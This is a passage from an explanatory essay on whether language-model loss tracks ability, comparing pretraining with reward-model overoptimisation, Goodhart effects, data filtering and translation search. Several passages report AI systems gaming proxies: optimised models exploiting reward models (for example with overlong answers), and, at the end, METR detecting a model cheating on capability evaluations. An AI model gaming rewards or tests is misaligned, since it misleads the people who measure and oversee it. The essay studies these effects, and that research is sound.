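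The first two models have nearly equal total losses, but their reducible losses differ more. The floor for this text is 3.196 nats, so the normal model has a reducible loss of 0.008 and the spoiled one has 0.010, about a quarter more. That difference cannot be the whole explanation, because the lookup table has no reducible loss and still does worse.

Saunshi and colleagues' theory assumes that a weighted sum of the true probabilities solves the task, so it does not explain why a trained network's representations supported better answers than those probabilities did. But a linear probe can only use information that a weighted sum can extract, and the lookup table may have failed partly because it stores information in a different form. A more powerful classifier might have done better with the same probabilities.

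Two ordinary changes, training after the loss had stopped falling and using a larger model, also improved performance on the tasks without much change in loss. The larger model raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov model and 2.0 on the OPT text. This gain from size supports part of the common-cause argument, since the loss did not reflect it.

These effects were strongest close to the irreducible floor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that getting that close on real, large-scale text was computationally infeasible. Du's models were further from the floor, which may be why large and small models with the same loss differed so little.

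### Why ordinary training avoids the bad solutions

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that gradient descent prefers *flat minima*. A minimum is a setting of the parameters from which no small change lowers the loss, and it is flat if small changes barely raise the loss either. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, Tr(H), which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction. If someone adds independent random noise with variance σ² to every parameter, the loss rises on average by about

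½ × σ² × Tr(H)

so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum. In a comparison on a third grammar task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%. The spoiled model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The same small amount of noise would raise the spoiled model's loss about 2.4 times as much.

Training keeps moving the parameters even at the lowest possible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so each batch still produces a nonzero gradient, although these gradients average to zero. At a minimum where the model matches the true probabilities, the covariance of the gradients equals the Hessian, so the parameters jitter most in the directions where the loss rises most steeply. Many parameter settings share the same minimal loss, and the jitter gradually moves the parameters towards the flatter ones. Liu and colleagues prove that, over a long time and with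 a tiny learning rate, the average movement acts like gradient descent on the trace of the Hessian.

The proof starts from a model that has already reached the minimum loss, and it assumes that the settings that achieve this minimum form a smooth, connected surface. It covers plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW. In those experiments, the trace did fall after the loss had converged, and task accuracy rose as the trace fell, by 1.6 points on the grammar and 4.0 on the hidden Markov model.

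The same account applies to model size. A small network can be copied into a larger one without changing its predictions, for instance by filling the extra parameters with zeros. The larger network therefore has every solution the smaller one has, plus others that may be flatter. On the grammar, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as the models grew.

Liu and colleagues prove that a flat solution is better at tasks for a toy language of brackets, in which every sentence has as many left brackets as right ones. A model can fill in a missing bracket by counting the two kinds, which takes only two artificial neurons, or it can memorise the answers with a large set of random features, many of which cancel each other out. Both methods predict perfectly, but the cancellation makes the second one sharp. The flattest solution counts the brackets, so it also works on random strings that break the language's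 rule. With n training examples for this new task, the probe performs perfectly with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is 99.9% for ten examples.

Models with low loss and poor abilities exist, but Liu's team had to construct them because ordinary training did not produce them. The theorems about Goodhart's law assume that selection depends only on the proxy. In these experiments, however, training also favoured flatter solutions among those with the same loss, and the flatter solutions were better at the tasks. The experiments do not establish that flatness helps as much in large models trained on real text, where the theorem's assumptions may fail.

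### Loss and judged quality in real tasks

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested both loss and flatness on practical tasks. The three are employees of Baseten, an AI infrastructure company, and their four datasets came from its customers' tasks, such as answering support requests and writing documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which each have about 8 billion parameters, in 224 runs that varied the learning rate and batch size. Some runs updated the whole model, while others used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. GPT-5.5 then graded the models' answers using criteria that Baseten had developed with the customers.

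When the model, dataset and fine-tuning method were the same, runs with lower loss tended to produce better answers. Across the four combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between loss and answer quality ranged from −0.38 to −0.88. Every run in a comparison used the same model and number of training examples, so scale cannot explain these correlations. This is good evidence against the claim that loss correlates with ability only because both depend on scale.

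The tasks suited loss as a proxy, though. The training examples had been revised repeatedly until they passed the same kind of evaluation that the team later used, so predicting them well was close to doing the job well. Some runs also had badly chosen learning rates, which would worsen both the loss and the answers, so the correlation may be weaker among well-tuned runs. In two of the 16 combinations of model, method and dataset, the losses were very similar and the rank correlation was about +0.13, so the team could not use loss to tell which of those runs was better.

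Loss was a much worse guide across model families. O'Neill and colleagues also tested nine base models before fine-tuning, six from the Qwen family and three from the Llama family. Across all nine, loss and judged quality had a correlation of only −0.35, although the relation was clearer within each family. On some tasks, Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size but gave worse answers. The families use different tokenizers, so their losses per token aren't strictly comparable, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The rest could come from differences in what the models had learned in training.

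Loss on more carefully chosen text may track ability better across model families. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) gave three base models, two from Nvidia's Nemotron family and one from Qwen, the same fine-tuning on 16.8 billion tokens. It compared their loss before fine-tuning, measured on the decisive actions in records of coding agents at work, with their scores afterward on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Losses of 0.149, 0.100 and 0.092 bits per byte corresponded to scores of 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2. Three models would fall in the right order by chance one time in six, so the result is encouraging but not firm.

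Model size appears to explain most of the correlation between flatness and judged quality across O'Neill's nine base models, since larger models were both flatter and better at the tasks. The flatness measure, on which lower means flatter, had a correlation of −0.90 with quality and −0.95 with size. After the team accounted for size, the correlation with quality was only about −0.15.

Among the fine-tuned models, knowing flatness as well as loss did not reliably improve predictions of quality on the customers' tasks. In one group, sharper solutions were associated with better answers. But when the team compared pairs of runs whose losses were within 0.01 nats of each other, the flatter run had the higher score in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the group, so there may be a weak effect that the broader analysis missed.

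Flatness was more informative about abilities that fine-tuning might damage. O'Neill and colleagues compared eight models trained with two optimisers, AdamW and the newer Muon. The flatter models did better on IFEval, a test of following general instructions, with a rank correlation of −0.71, compared with −0.36 for loss. On all four datasets, the Muon model was flatter and scored higher than the AdamW model. Liu's claim was about transfer to new tasks, so this comparison comes closer to testing it than the results on the training tasks do.

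We cannot conclude from eight models that flatness caused the difference, since the optimisers may differ in other ways. Muon's advantage may also depend on the model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the fine-tuning gap between the optimisers reverses as the amount of pretraining data changes. In some of its 72 small language models, it took much larger random changes to the weights than in others to raise the loss by 0.05 nats.

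### Lower loss before fine-tuning, worse results after it

Developers also need a base model to learn well from post-training, a capacity that Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) call *plasticity*. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, they found that some models with a lower loss have less plasticity.

Han and colleagues varied *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks each parameter slightly at every training step. The shrinkage is γλ times the parameter's current value, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. A common default for λ is 0.1. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks that included mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension.

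The clearest reversal came from a model with 1 billion parameters and 140 training tokens per parameter. The default weight decay gave a loss of 2.609 nats. Raising the weight decay to 0.3 and 1.0 gave higher losses, 2.621 and 2.706, but both of those models did noticeably better than the default on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule that doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, the increase to 2.706 is roughly what one would expect from making the model 40% smaller.

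With the standard 20 tokens per parameter, loss was a better guide to choosing weight decay. Values between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest loss, and 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the same value gave both the lowest loss and the best fine-tuned results. Even in this study, models with lower loss tended to do better after fine-tuning, although each group contained at most ten models.

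Han and colleagues suggest several reasons for the effect. In models with more weight decay, a linear probe recovered the sentiment or topic of a text more easily, so fine-tuning may have had less to change. These models also overfitted their training text less and had simpler patterns of attention. The study does not establish how much each difference contributed. The authors also caution that, for very large models trained for very long, a markedly lower loss may help more than plasticity.

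Training a model for longer can make it harder to adapt. This matters because developers often *overtrain* models, using far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) fine-tuned versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining on a set of chat data. With longer pretraining, loss on new examples from the same dataset kept falling, but loss on a different chat dataset levelled off or got slightly worse. The later versions were also more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. They were about equally good at chat, with each winning nearly half of its comparisons against the final version. The damage was small, but the extra pretraining also brought little benefit on this measure.

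A difference between models can also stay hidden through one stage of further training and appear in the next. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six branches of one model that differed only in their last 500 million pretraining tokens, at most 1% of the tokens that came before. After the same fine-tuning, the branches scored within about one point of each other on tests of instruction following, refusals and general capability. But they ended up very different after identical further training on both preferences between answers and tasks with checkable answers. Matching models on current performance therefore doesn't guarantee that they will learn equally well, and there is little reason to expect that matching them on average loss would.

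Scale may help in a way that loss does not fully capture. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that in small pretrained models, hardly any nearby parameter settings are noticeably better at a given task, while in large, well-pretrained models a substantial fraction are. These large models can be improved by trying many random changes to their parameters, keeping the best few versions and combining their answers by vote, which worked about as well as several standard reinforcement learning methods. Larger models could therefore be easier to improve as well as better at prediction. But they also have lower losses, so showing that the share of better settings nearby matters separately would require comparing models that differ in this share but have equal loss.

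A sparse *mixture-of-experts* model could be worse at reasoning than an ordinary model with the same loss. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them on each token. In O'Neill and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion were active at a time, typically reached the same loss as an ordinary model with about 8.5 billion. The extra experts provide room to store more facts, which helps with prediction, but they don't add computation to each token. Multi-step reasoning may depend more on that computation than on stored facts. O'Neill and colleagues graded fine-tuned answers only from ordinary models, so their grading doesn't test this possibility.

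### Changing size, data and training time separately

Most comparisons of language models vary several kinds of scale together. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) varied them one at a time, in models that read molecules as strings of symbols. They trained the models to fill in missing symbols, then tested how well the models predicted 36 molecular properties. In every experiment, more scale lowered the pretraining loss.

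Increasing model size from 60,000 to 204 million parameters usually improved predictions of molecular properties. For a model with 4.9 million parameters, increasing the data from 0.7 billion to 2.7 billion tokens typically helped, but performance then levelled off or declined. Training for longer helped least. Fine-tuned performance stopped improving early, and on 26 of the 36 tasks a linear probe tended to do worse as the pretraining loss fell. The trace of the Hessian also fell steadily but did not reliably predict performance.

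If every reduction in loss were equally useful, longer training should have helped, just as larger models did. But the setting was extreme, since the full dataset had about 8,700 tokens for each parameter of the fixed model, compared with 20 in the Chinchilla recipe, and the model went through it four times. Molecules also differ from ordinary text, which often discusses the things people later ask a model about. The result is a reason for caution about training a tiny model for a very long time, but weaker evidence about how a large language model improves during a normal run.

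### Why training data matters more than architecture

*Loss-to-loss scaling laws* offer a broader view of when a fall in loss carries over. They relate a model's loss on one text to its loss on another text or task. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, fitted such curves to more than 6,000 saved versions of models, using the form

L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x and L_y are the losses on two datasets. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus can reach on those datasets, and K and κ determine the shape of the curve. For the tasks, the team used a model's loss on the correct answer, given the question.

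Suppose that K is 0.8, κ is 1, E_x is 2 and E_y is 1. When a model's general loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 nats, its task loss falls from 1.8 to 1.4. If a different training corpus raised E_y to 1.3 and changed nothing else, a general loss of 2.5 would correspond to a task loss of 1.7. The two losses would be strongly correlated under either corpus, but the same general loss would predict a different task loss for each.

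Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the training corpus shifted the curve the most, while changing the tokenizer had a moderate effect. Models with different sizes or context lengths stayed on the same curve. Even switching from a transformer to Mamba, a very different architecture, made little difference. To compare corpora fairly, the team measured every model's general loss on the same text.

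A likely reason is that the corpus determines what there is to learn. A model trained on everyday web pages may become very good at predicting web pages without learning much chemistry, and a better architecture cannot supply facts that the text leaves out. If networks tend to learn common patterns first, as Michaud and colleagues theorize, the corpus also affects the order of learning. A more efficient architecture would then learn the same patterns sooner, but in much the same order. Mayilvahanan's team suggests that different architectures may learn similar representations from the same text, but leaves open whether they do.

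Larger and smaller models followed the same curve relating general loss to task loss. If size improved task performance other than by improving prediction, larger models should have had lower task losses than smaller ones with the same general loss. The result extends Du and colleagues' finding to more architectures and corpora, and counts against the view that loss is merely a by-product of scale.

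The finding has limits. The largest models the team trained itself had about 420 million parameters. A lower loss on correct answers also doesn't always mean more correct answers. On two sets of science questions, the Mamba models followed the curve but never did better than chance. The team tested only a narrow range of training settings, with weight decay of 0.033 or 0.1, and measured performance without fine-tuning. Han and colleagues tried much higher weight decay and fine-tuned the models first, so a large effect after fine-tuning doesn't contradict a stable curve before it.

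Less conventional training methods can also change the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite work in which researchers gradually added layers to a model during training, initializing the new layers with copies of layers from the smaller version. This markedly changed the relationship between perplexity and accuracy.

### Which reductions in loss carry over

Scale accounts for much of the correlation across published models, as the common-cause argument holds. But loss also tracks quality when scale is fixed, as in O'Neill's runs, and in the models that Du's and Mayilvahanan's teams studied, size adds little to predictions of quality once loss is known. Scale appears to help largely by improving prediction, with some additional benefit when loss is near its irreducible floor and possibly in further training.

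A lower loss is most likely to bring greater ability when it comes from more parameters, a moderate increase in varied text, or better tuning within the same recipe. The same is probably true of a more efficient architecture if the training data and tokenizer stay the same, though sparse models need a separate check on reasoning. Developers have less reason to trust a lower loss that comes from a different data mixture, since the model may have learned about different subjects. They should also be wary of reductions from very long training or weaker weight decay if they intend to train the model further. In those cases, they can give each candidate the same post-training and compare the results on the tasks, which takes more work than measuring the loss but tests the model they will use.

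## Optimising a loss compared with optimising a reward

After pretraining a language model, developers often adjust it to earn higher scores from a *reward model*, a second model that has learned to imitate human judgements. As Goodhart's law predicts, the score can keep rising while the quality of the answers rises at first and then falls. If pretraining works in the same way, loss should eventually stop tracking ability too. If it doesn't, the differences between the two methods may explain why loss and ability have stayed correlated.

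### A reward that rises and then falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Its score, the "gold" reward, was the goal. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons. The smaller models' scores were the proxy. The team could then optimise an answering model against the proxy and see how the gold reward changed.

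They did this in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the training software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The team measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's, which is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed

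Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast performance on the goal improves at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall.

If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward is 1 − 0.4d. The slope reaches zero at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Reaching that divergence takes about 1,400 sampled answers per prompt.

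| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.72 | 4.44 | 0.50 |

The first ten answers bring 72% of the maximum gain. Going from 1,400 answers to 60,000 loses only 7% of that maximum, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion answers. The gain falls slowly under best-of-n because each further step along the curve takes many more answers than the last.

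If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks much further out, at d = 4.5, with a gold reward of 1.8. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a given improvement, but its gold reward reached a higher peak.

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they later tried 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold reward and delayed its fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned little. The team tried only two sizes of answering model, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, so the more capable model did not exploit the proxy any faster.

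Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model would slow the growth of the gold reward but never reverse it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute most of the fall in gold reward to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. In other experiments, for example, they had seen optimised models write very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

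A reward model is also trained by minimising a loss, as it learns to predict which of two answers the judge will prefer. When the team compared reward models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, those with equal validation loss seemed about equally robust when used to pick the best of 1,000 answers. The team calls this evidence weak, but it suggests that the loss was a good guide to a reward model's quality, even though the model's score became unreliable for judging answers in the same experiments.

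Weak optimisation is unlikely to explain why pretraining has avoided such a fall. A calibrated model with a loss of 2 nats per token has a KL divergence of about 8.8 nats per token from a uniform distribution over 50,257 tokens. Over a 100-token answer, that adds up to about 880 nats, compared with 6.25 for the whole answer in the best-of-n example. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, but the difference here is about 140-fold.

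### Why the goal turns down

The true reward can rise and then fall in the same way even when the proxy was not learned from data. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) tested agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with proxy rewards set in advance. As optimisation got stronger, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

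Their explanation is geometric. Each strategy is a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible strategies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward increases steadily in one direction across it. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, following the proxy improves both at first. But when the strategy reaches a side of the shape, it can only continue along that side, which may lower the true reward.

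Suppose an agent has three hours to divide between research and polish. With x hours of research and y hours of polish, the true reward is 2x + y and the proxy is x + 2y. Starting from zero hours of each, an agent that follows the proxy's gradient adds two hours of polish for every hour of research. It uses up the three hours with one hour of research and two of polish, which gives a proxy of 5 and a true reward of 4. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by replacing research with polish. It ends up with three hours of polish, a proxy of 6 and a true reward of 3.

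The two rewards in this example point in directions about 37 degrees apart. If the proxy were 2x + 1.5y, the angle would be smaller, and the agent would replace polish with research once all its time was in use. The true reward would then rise to its maximum of 6, even though the proxy would still be wrong.

Karwowski and colleagues used this to derive a rule for when to stop optimising. If the angle between the rewards is at most θ, optimisation should end once the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its steepest rate. In the example, that threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit until the time runs out and 0.71 afterwards, so the agent would stop at that point. The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires developers to know how wrong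 their proxy might be.

A network of fixed size may face a similar trade-off. While it has spare capacity, it can learn punctuation without losing arithmetic. Once that capacity is used up, lowering the average loss might mean losing a rare skill to gain a more common one. Developers have kept building larger networks, which relaxes this limit and may have helped to keep ability rising.

### Penalties and very large errors

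The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. If the penalty has weight w, the best strategy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/w), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If w is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one answer by 1 point, that error alone multiplies the answer's odds by about 22,000, so optimisation strongly favours overrated answers even with the penalty.

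Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail completely when errors in the proxy reward have heavy tails. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t², so the original model gives an answer with an error above a million once in a trillion answers. If it learned to give such answers once in 100,000, the average proxy reward would rise by at least 10. The KL divergence would be only about 0.00015 nats, and the other 99,999 answers would be no better than before. With light-tailed errors, a small KL divergence can bring only a small gain in reward.

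To see whether a real reward model had such a weakness, the team searched for high-scoring strings of tokens on Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model. The best string scored only about 1.9 points above average, and it was so improbable that a model which produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats. The search found no way to reach an enormous score with a small KL divergence, although a stronger search might. The true reward can fall even without such extreme errors, as the example with research and polish shows.

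Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward would rule out this failure, and the negative of the training loss is bounded.

### What later work changed

Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the answering model on preference comparisons without first building a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

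Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap in the 2022 results, which gave no clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold reward from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of gold rewards and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With σ and p both at 1, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2 when K is large. So 500 times as much data buys about 37% more. With 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling stops rising once K passes 13.3 nats, because the comparisons contain too little information to guide any further selection.

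They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold reward reached by best-of-n, with up to 8,192 answers, grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of M. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is very slow. As in 2022, a model supplied the preferences instead of people.

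The theory also includes a case in which heavy optimisation is harmless. If the proxy gives each answer its expected gold reward, given everything in the comparisons, then expected proxy reward and expected gold reward are equal for any method of choosing answers from that information, so raising one raises the other. Optimising a proxy learned from limited data therefore doesn't have to lower the gold reward. That happens only when the proxy is systematically wrong about the answers that optimisation favours, and real reward models are wrong in this way because they extrapolate badly.

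Aouad and colleagues also review attempts to make reward models more robust, such as combining several models or lowering the reward for answers whose scores are uncertain. These methods reduce the damage, but developers still have to decide how far to optimise.

### Overfitting and fresh data

Training loss can fail as a proxy in the same way if a model is trained on the same text too many times. Gao, Schulman and Hilton note that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal is performance on new examples.

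Suppose the token A follows a context three times in four, but the training text contains the context only four times, with A after it each time, which happens by chance about 32% of the time. A model that trains on those four examples over and over might come to give A a probability of 0.99. Its training loss on them would be 0.01 nats, but its expected loss on new text would be 1.16. A model that had learned only that A was one of two equally likely tokens would have an expected loss of 0.69, so the repeated training would have left the first model worse at predicting new text than one that knows almost nothing about this context.

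When a model trains on each passage about once, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, its loss on a passage it has not seen before is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new text. The gradient therefore points, on average, in the direction that lowers the loss on new text, so training comes close to optimising the validation loss directly, with some noise from batch to batch.

In the reward-model experiments, training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold reward. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially, so the improvement came from the additional data, not the additional training steps.

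Fresh judgements can also help when developers optimise a reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton consider dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds and training a new reward model on new answers before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances add together, this increases the final gold reward by βd ln k. With the invented figures for reinforcement learning above, two rounds would add about 1.2 to a peak of 1.8. The formula cannot hold for unlimited k, but it shows why developers collect new preferences as a model changes.

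Maier and colleagues distinguish the error caused by finite data from the errors caused by a network that is too small or an optimiser that stops short of the best solution. Finite data replaces the objective with a slightly different one, while the other two leave it unchanged. Training on trillions of fresh tokens greatly reduces the difference between the two objectives, but this only keeps the training loss close to the validation loss.

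### When stricter selection of text made models worse

Developers also optimise a proxy when they choose the text for pretraining. Much of the web is junk, so they may train a classifier to recognise good text and discard whatever scores poorly. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) tested whether stricter filtering is always better.

His classifier compared ordinary web pages with OpenWebText2, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. He made six training sets, discarding between 41% and 93% of the pages he drew on, and started with more raw text when the filter was stricter so that every set came to 40 gigabytes. He then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on 13 tasks. Average accuracy rose at first as the filter became stricter, then fell. On nearly every task, the model trained on the most heavily filtered text was not the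 best, although several tasks were too noisy to show a trend.

Gao suggested regressional Goodhart as the cause, but he and his colleagues later explained that this alone would not usually make the goal fall. Another of his tests suggests that the strict filter was removing whole kinds of useful text because they looked unlike OpenWebText2. He measured how much of each training set resembled books. If the filter favoured good writing in general, this share should have grown as filtering became stricter. Instead, it stayed about level until the filter discarded around 60% of the pages, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier.

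Moderate filtering helped, so the result doesn't show that filtering is bad. The experiment also used one simple classifier, and the best setting varied between tasks. The problem came from using a proxy for quality to select the training text, not from gradient descent, since each model learned from the text it received. Pretraining can therefore include an ordinary Goodhart failure even if its loss function is sound.

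### Searching for the most likely output

A model's probabilities can also be a very poor target to maximise, even after training has made them accurate on average. In machine translation, for example, a more thorough search for the translation with the highest probability can produce worse translations. There are too many candidates to check them all, so translation systems used *beam search*, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only a few of the most probable partial ones at each step.

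Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify the most probable translation with certainty. A translation's probability can only fall as it gets longer, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than a complete one. They used it to translate 2,169 sentences from English to German. The table gives their results, including BLEU, which measures quality by comparing a translation with one by a human.

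| Search method | BLEU | Failed to find the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search worked well because it usually failed to find it. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) likewise shows translation quality peaking when the search keeps ten partial translations, then declining as it keeps more.

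A translation model can give an empty translation a higher probability than any good one, because the probability of a translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.001 is more probable. Yet if the model sampled from these probabilities, it would produce the empty translation only about once in a thousand times. Most sentences have many good translations, which together can have most of the probability even if none of them is the most probable.

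The most probable translation was empty more often for long sentences, including almost all of those above 40 tokens. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original, exact search tended to produce translations only slightly above that minimum. Dividing each translation's score by its length corrected the lengths, but exact search still did not beat ordinary beam search. Better prediction helped, but a larger and better model still gave an empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences, about half as many as the first model.

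Stahlberg and Byrne treat the empty translations as a model error, but even a perfect predictor might give a blank a probability of 0.001 if one in a thousand training examples had a blank where the translation should be. Log-loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often things happen, even if the most probable output is a bad one. Minimising the loss over human text is therefore a different kind of optimisation from searching for the output with the highest probability under the model, though both use the same logarithms.

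### Which differences protect the loss

People who expect pretraining to be safer than reward optimisation can point to four differences. In pretraining, the target comes from data instead of a learned model. The model's outputs don't affect the text it is scored on. Each prediction is scored on its own, regardless of its consequences, and the best possible predictor is acceptable. The table marks where each case lacks one of these protections.

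| Case | Learned target | Outputs affect what is scored | Scored on a whole answer or outcome | Unacceptable optimum | Did the goal fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on fresh text | No | No | No | No | Not on average so far |
| Repeated training on a small sample | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strict quality filter | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learned reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
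| Karwowski's fixed proxies | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | In 19.3% of experiments |
| Search for the likeliest translation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |

A target that comes directly from data avoids the errors a reward model would add, but that alone doesn't make it safe to optimise. Overfitting happens even when the target is real text, and Karwowski and colleagues saw the true reward fall when they optimised proxies that weren't learned. A learned target doesn't always fail, either. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the ideal proxy can withstand any amount of optimisation.

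Keeping the model's outputs out of the scored text seems to matter more. In pretraining, the model receives the words a person wrote, even after it has predicted something else, so it cannot steer the text towards passages where its score would be misleading. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n allow this because the model writes the answers that the proxy scores. The translation experiments isolate the effect well, since the same model, with its parameters unchanged, gave reasonable results under a weak search and mostly useless ones under an exact search.

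This protection is limited. No model influenced the web pages in Gao's experiment, but strict filtering by the classifier did the same kind of damage. Models may also begin to influence their own training text. Maier and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that changes what its users like, and so changes the data its developers later retrain it on. If people publish text that a language model helped to write, later models will train on that text and get a low loss for predicting it. This loop is slower and less direct than reinforcement learning, but fresh text from such a source would not be independent of earlier models.

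Scoring predictions one at a time removes another way to raise the score without improving. A model rewarded for the overall predictability of text it wrote itself could score very well by repeating one word. In pretraining, a prediction gets no credit for making later tokens easier to predict. Karwowski and colleagues found that the fall in true reward was less severe for myopic agents, which give most weight to immediate reward. But short horizons don't prevent the fall, since best-of-n only chooses between finished answers, without planning, and still over-optimises.

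Overfitting is the most useful comparison for judging the last difference. As in ordinary pretraining, a model trained repeatedly on a small sample has a target taken from data, cannot influence that text and gets a separate score for each token. Its ability still falls, because a model gets the best possible score on the sample by memorising it, whereas on a fresh supply of text it needs the true probabilities.

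This is partly true by definition, because if the goal ends up lower than it was earlier in optimisation, the optimum must be worse than something that came before it. The difference is informative because log-loss is strictly proper, so researchers know its optimum before training, whereas nobody knows which answer would get the highest score from a reward model. Even so, an acceptable optimum doesn't guarantee steady progress towards it.

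The comparison supports the view that the correlation between loss and ability is expected. Proxies have stopped tracking what they stood for under much less optimisation than pretraining applies, and in each case the target was worse than the true probabilities of varied text. It is therefore reasonable to expect average ability to keep rising as the loss falls on fresh, varied text. The comparison gives less reason to expect the same of any particular skill, and no reason to expect it once developers begin to optimise a reward.

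### Cheating and the measurement of ability

Optimisation can also make ability harder to measure. Researchers usually measure ability with test scores, and a capable agent may be able to get a high score without doing the task. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a post that OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed and approved (METR, 2026). METR had tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic agent software.

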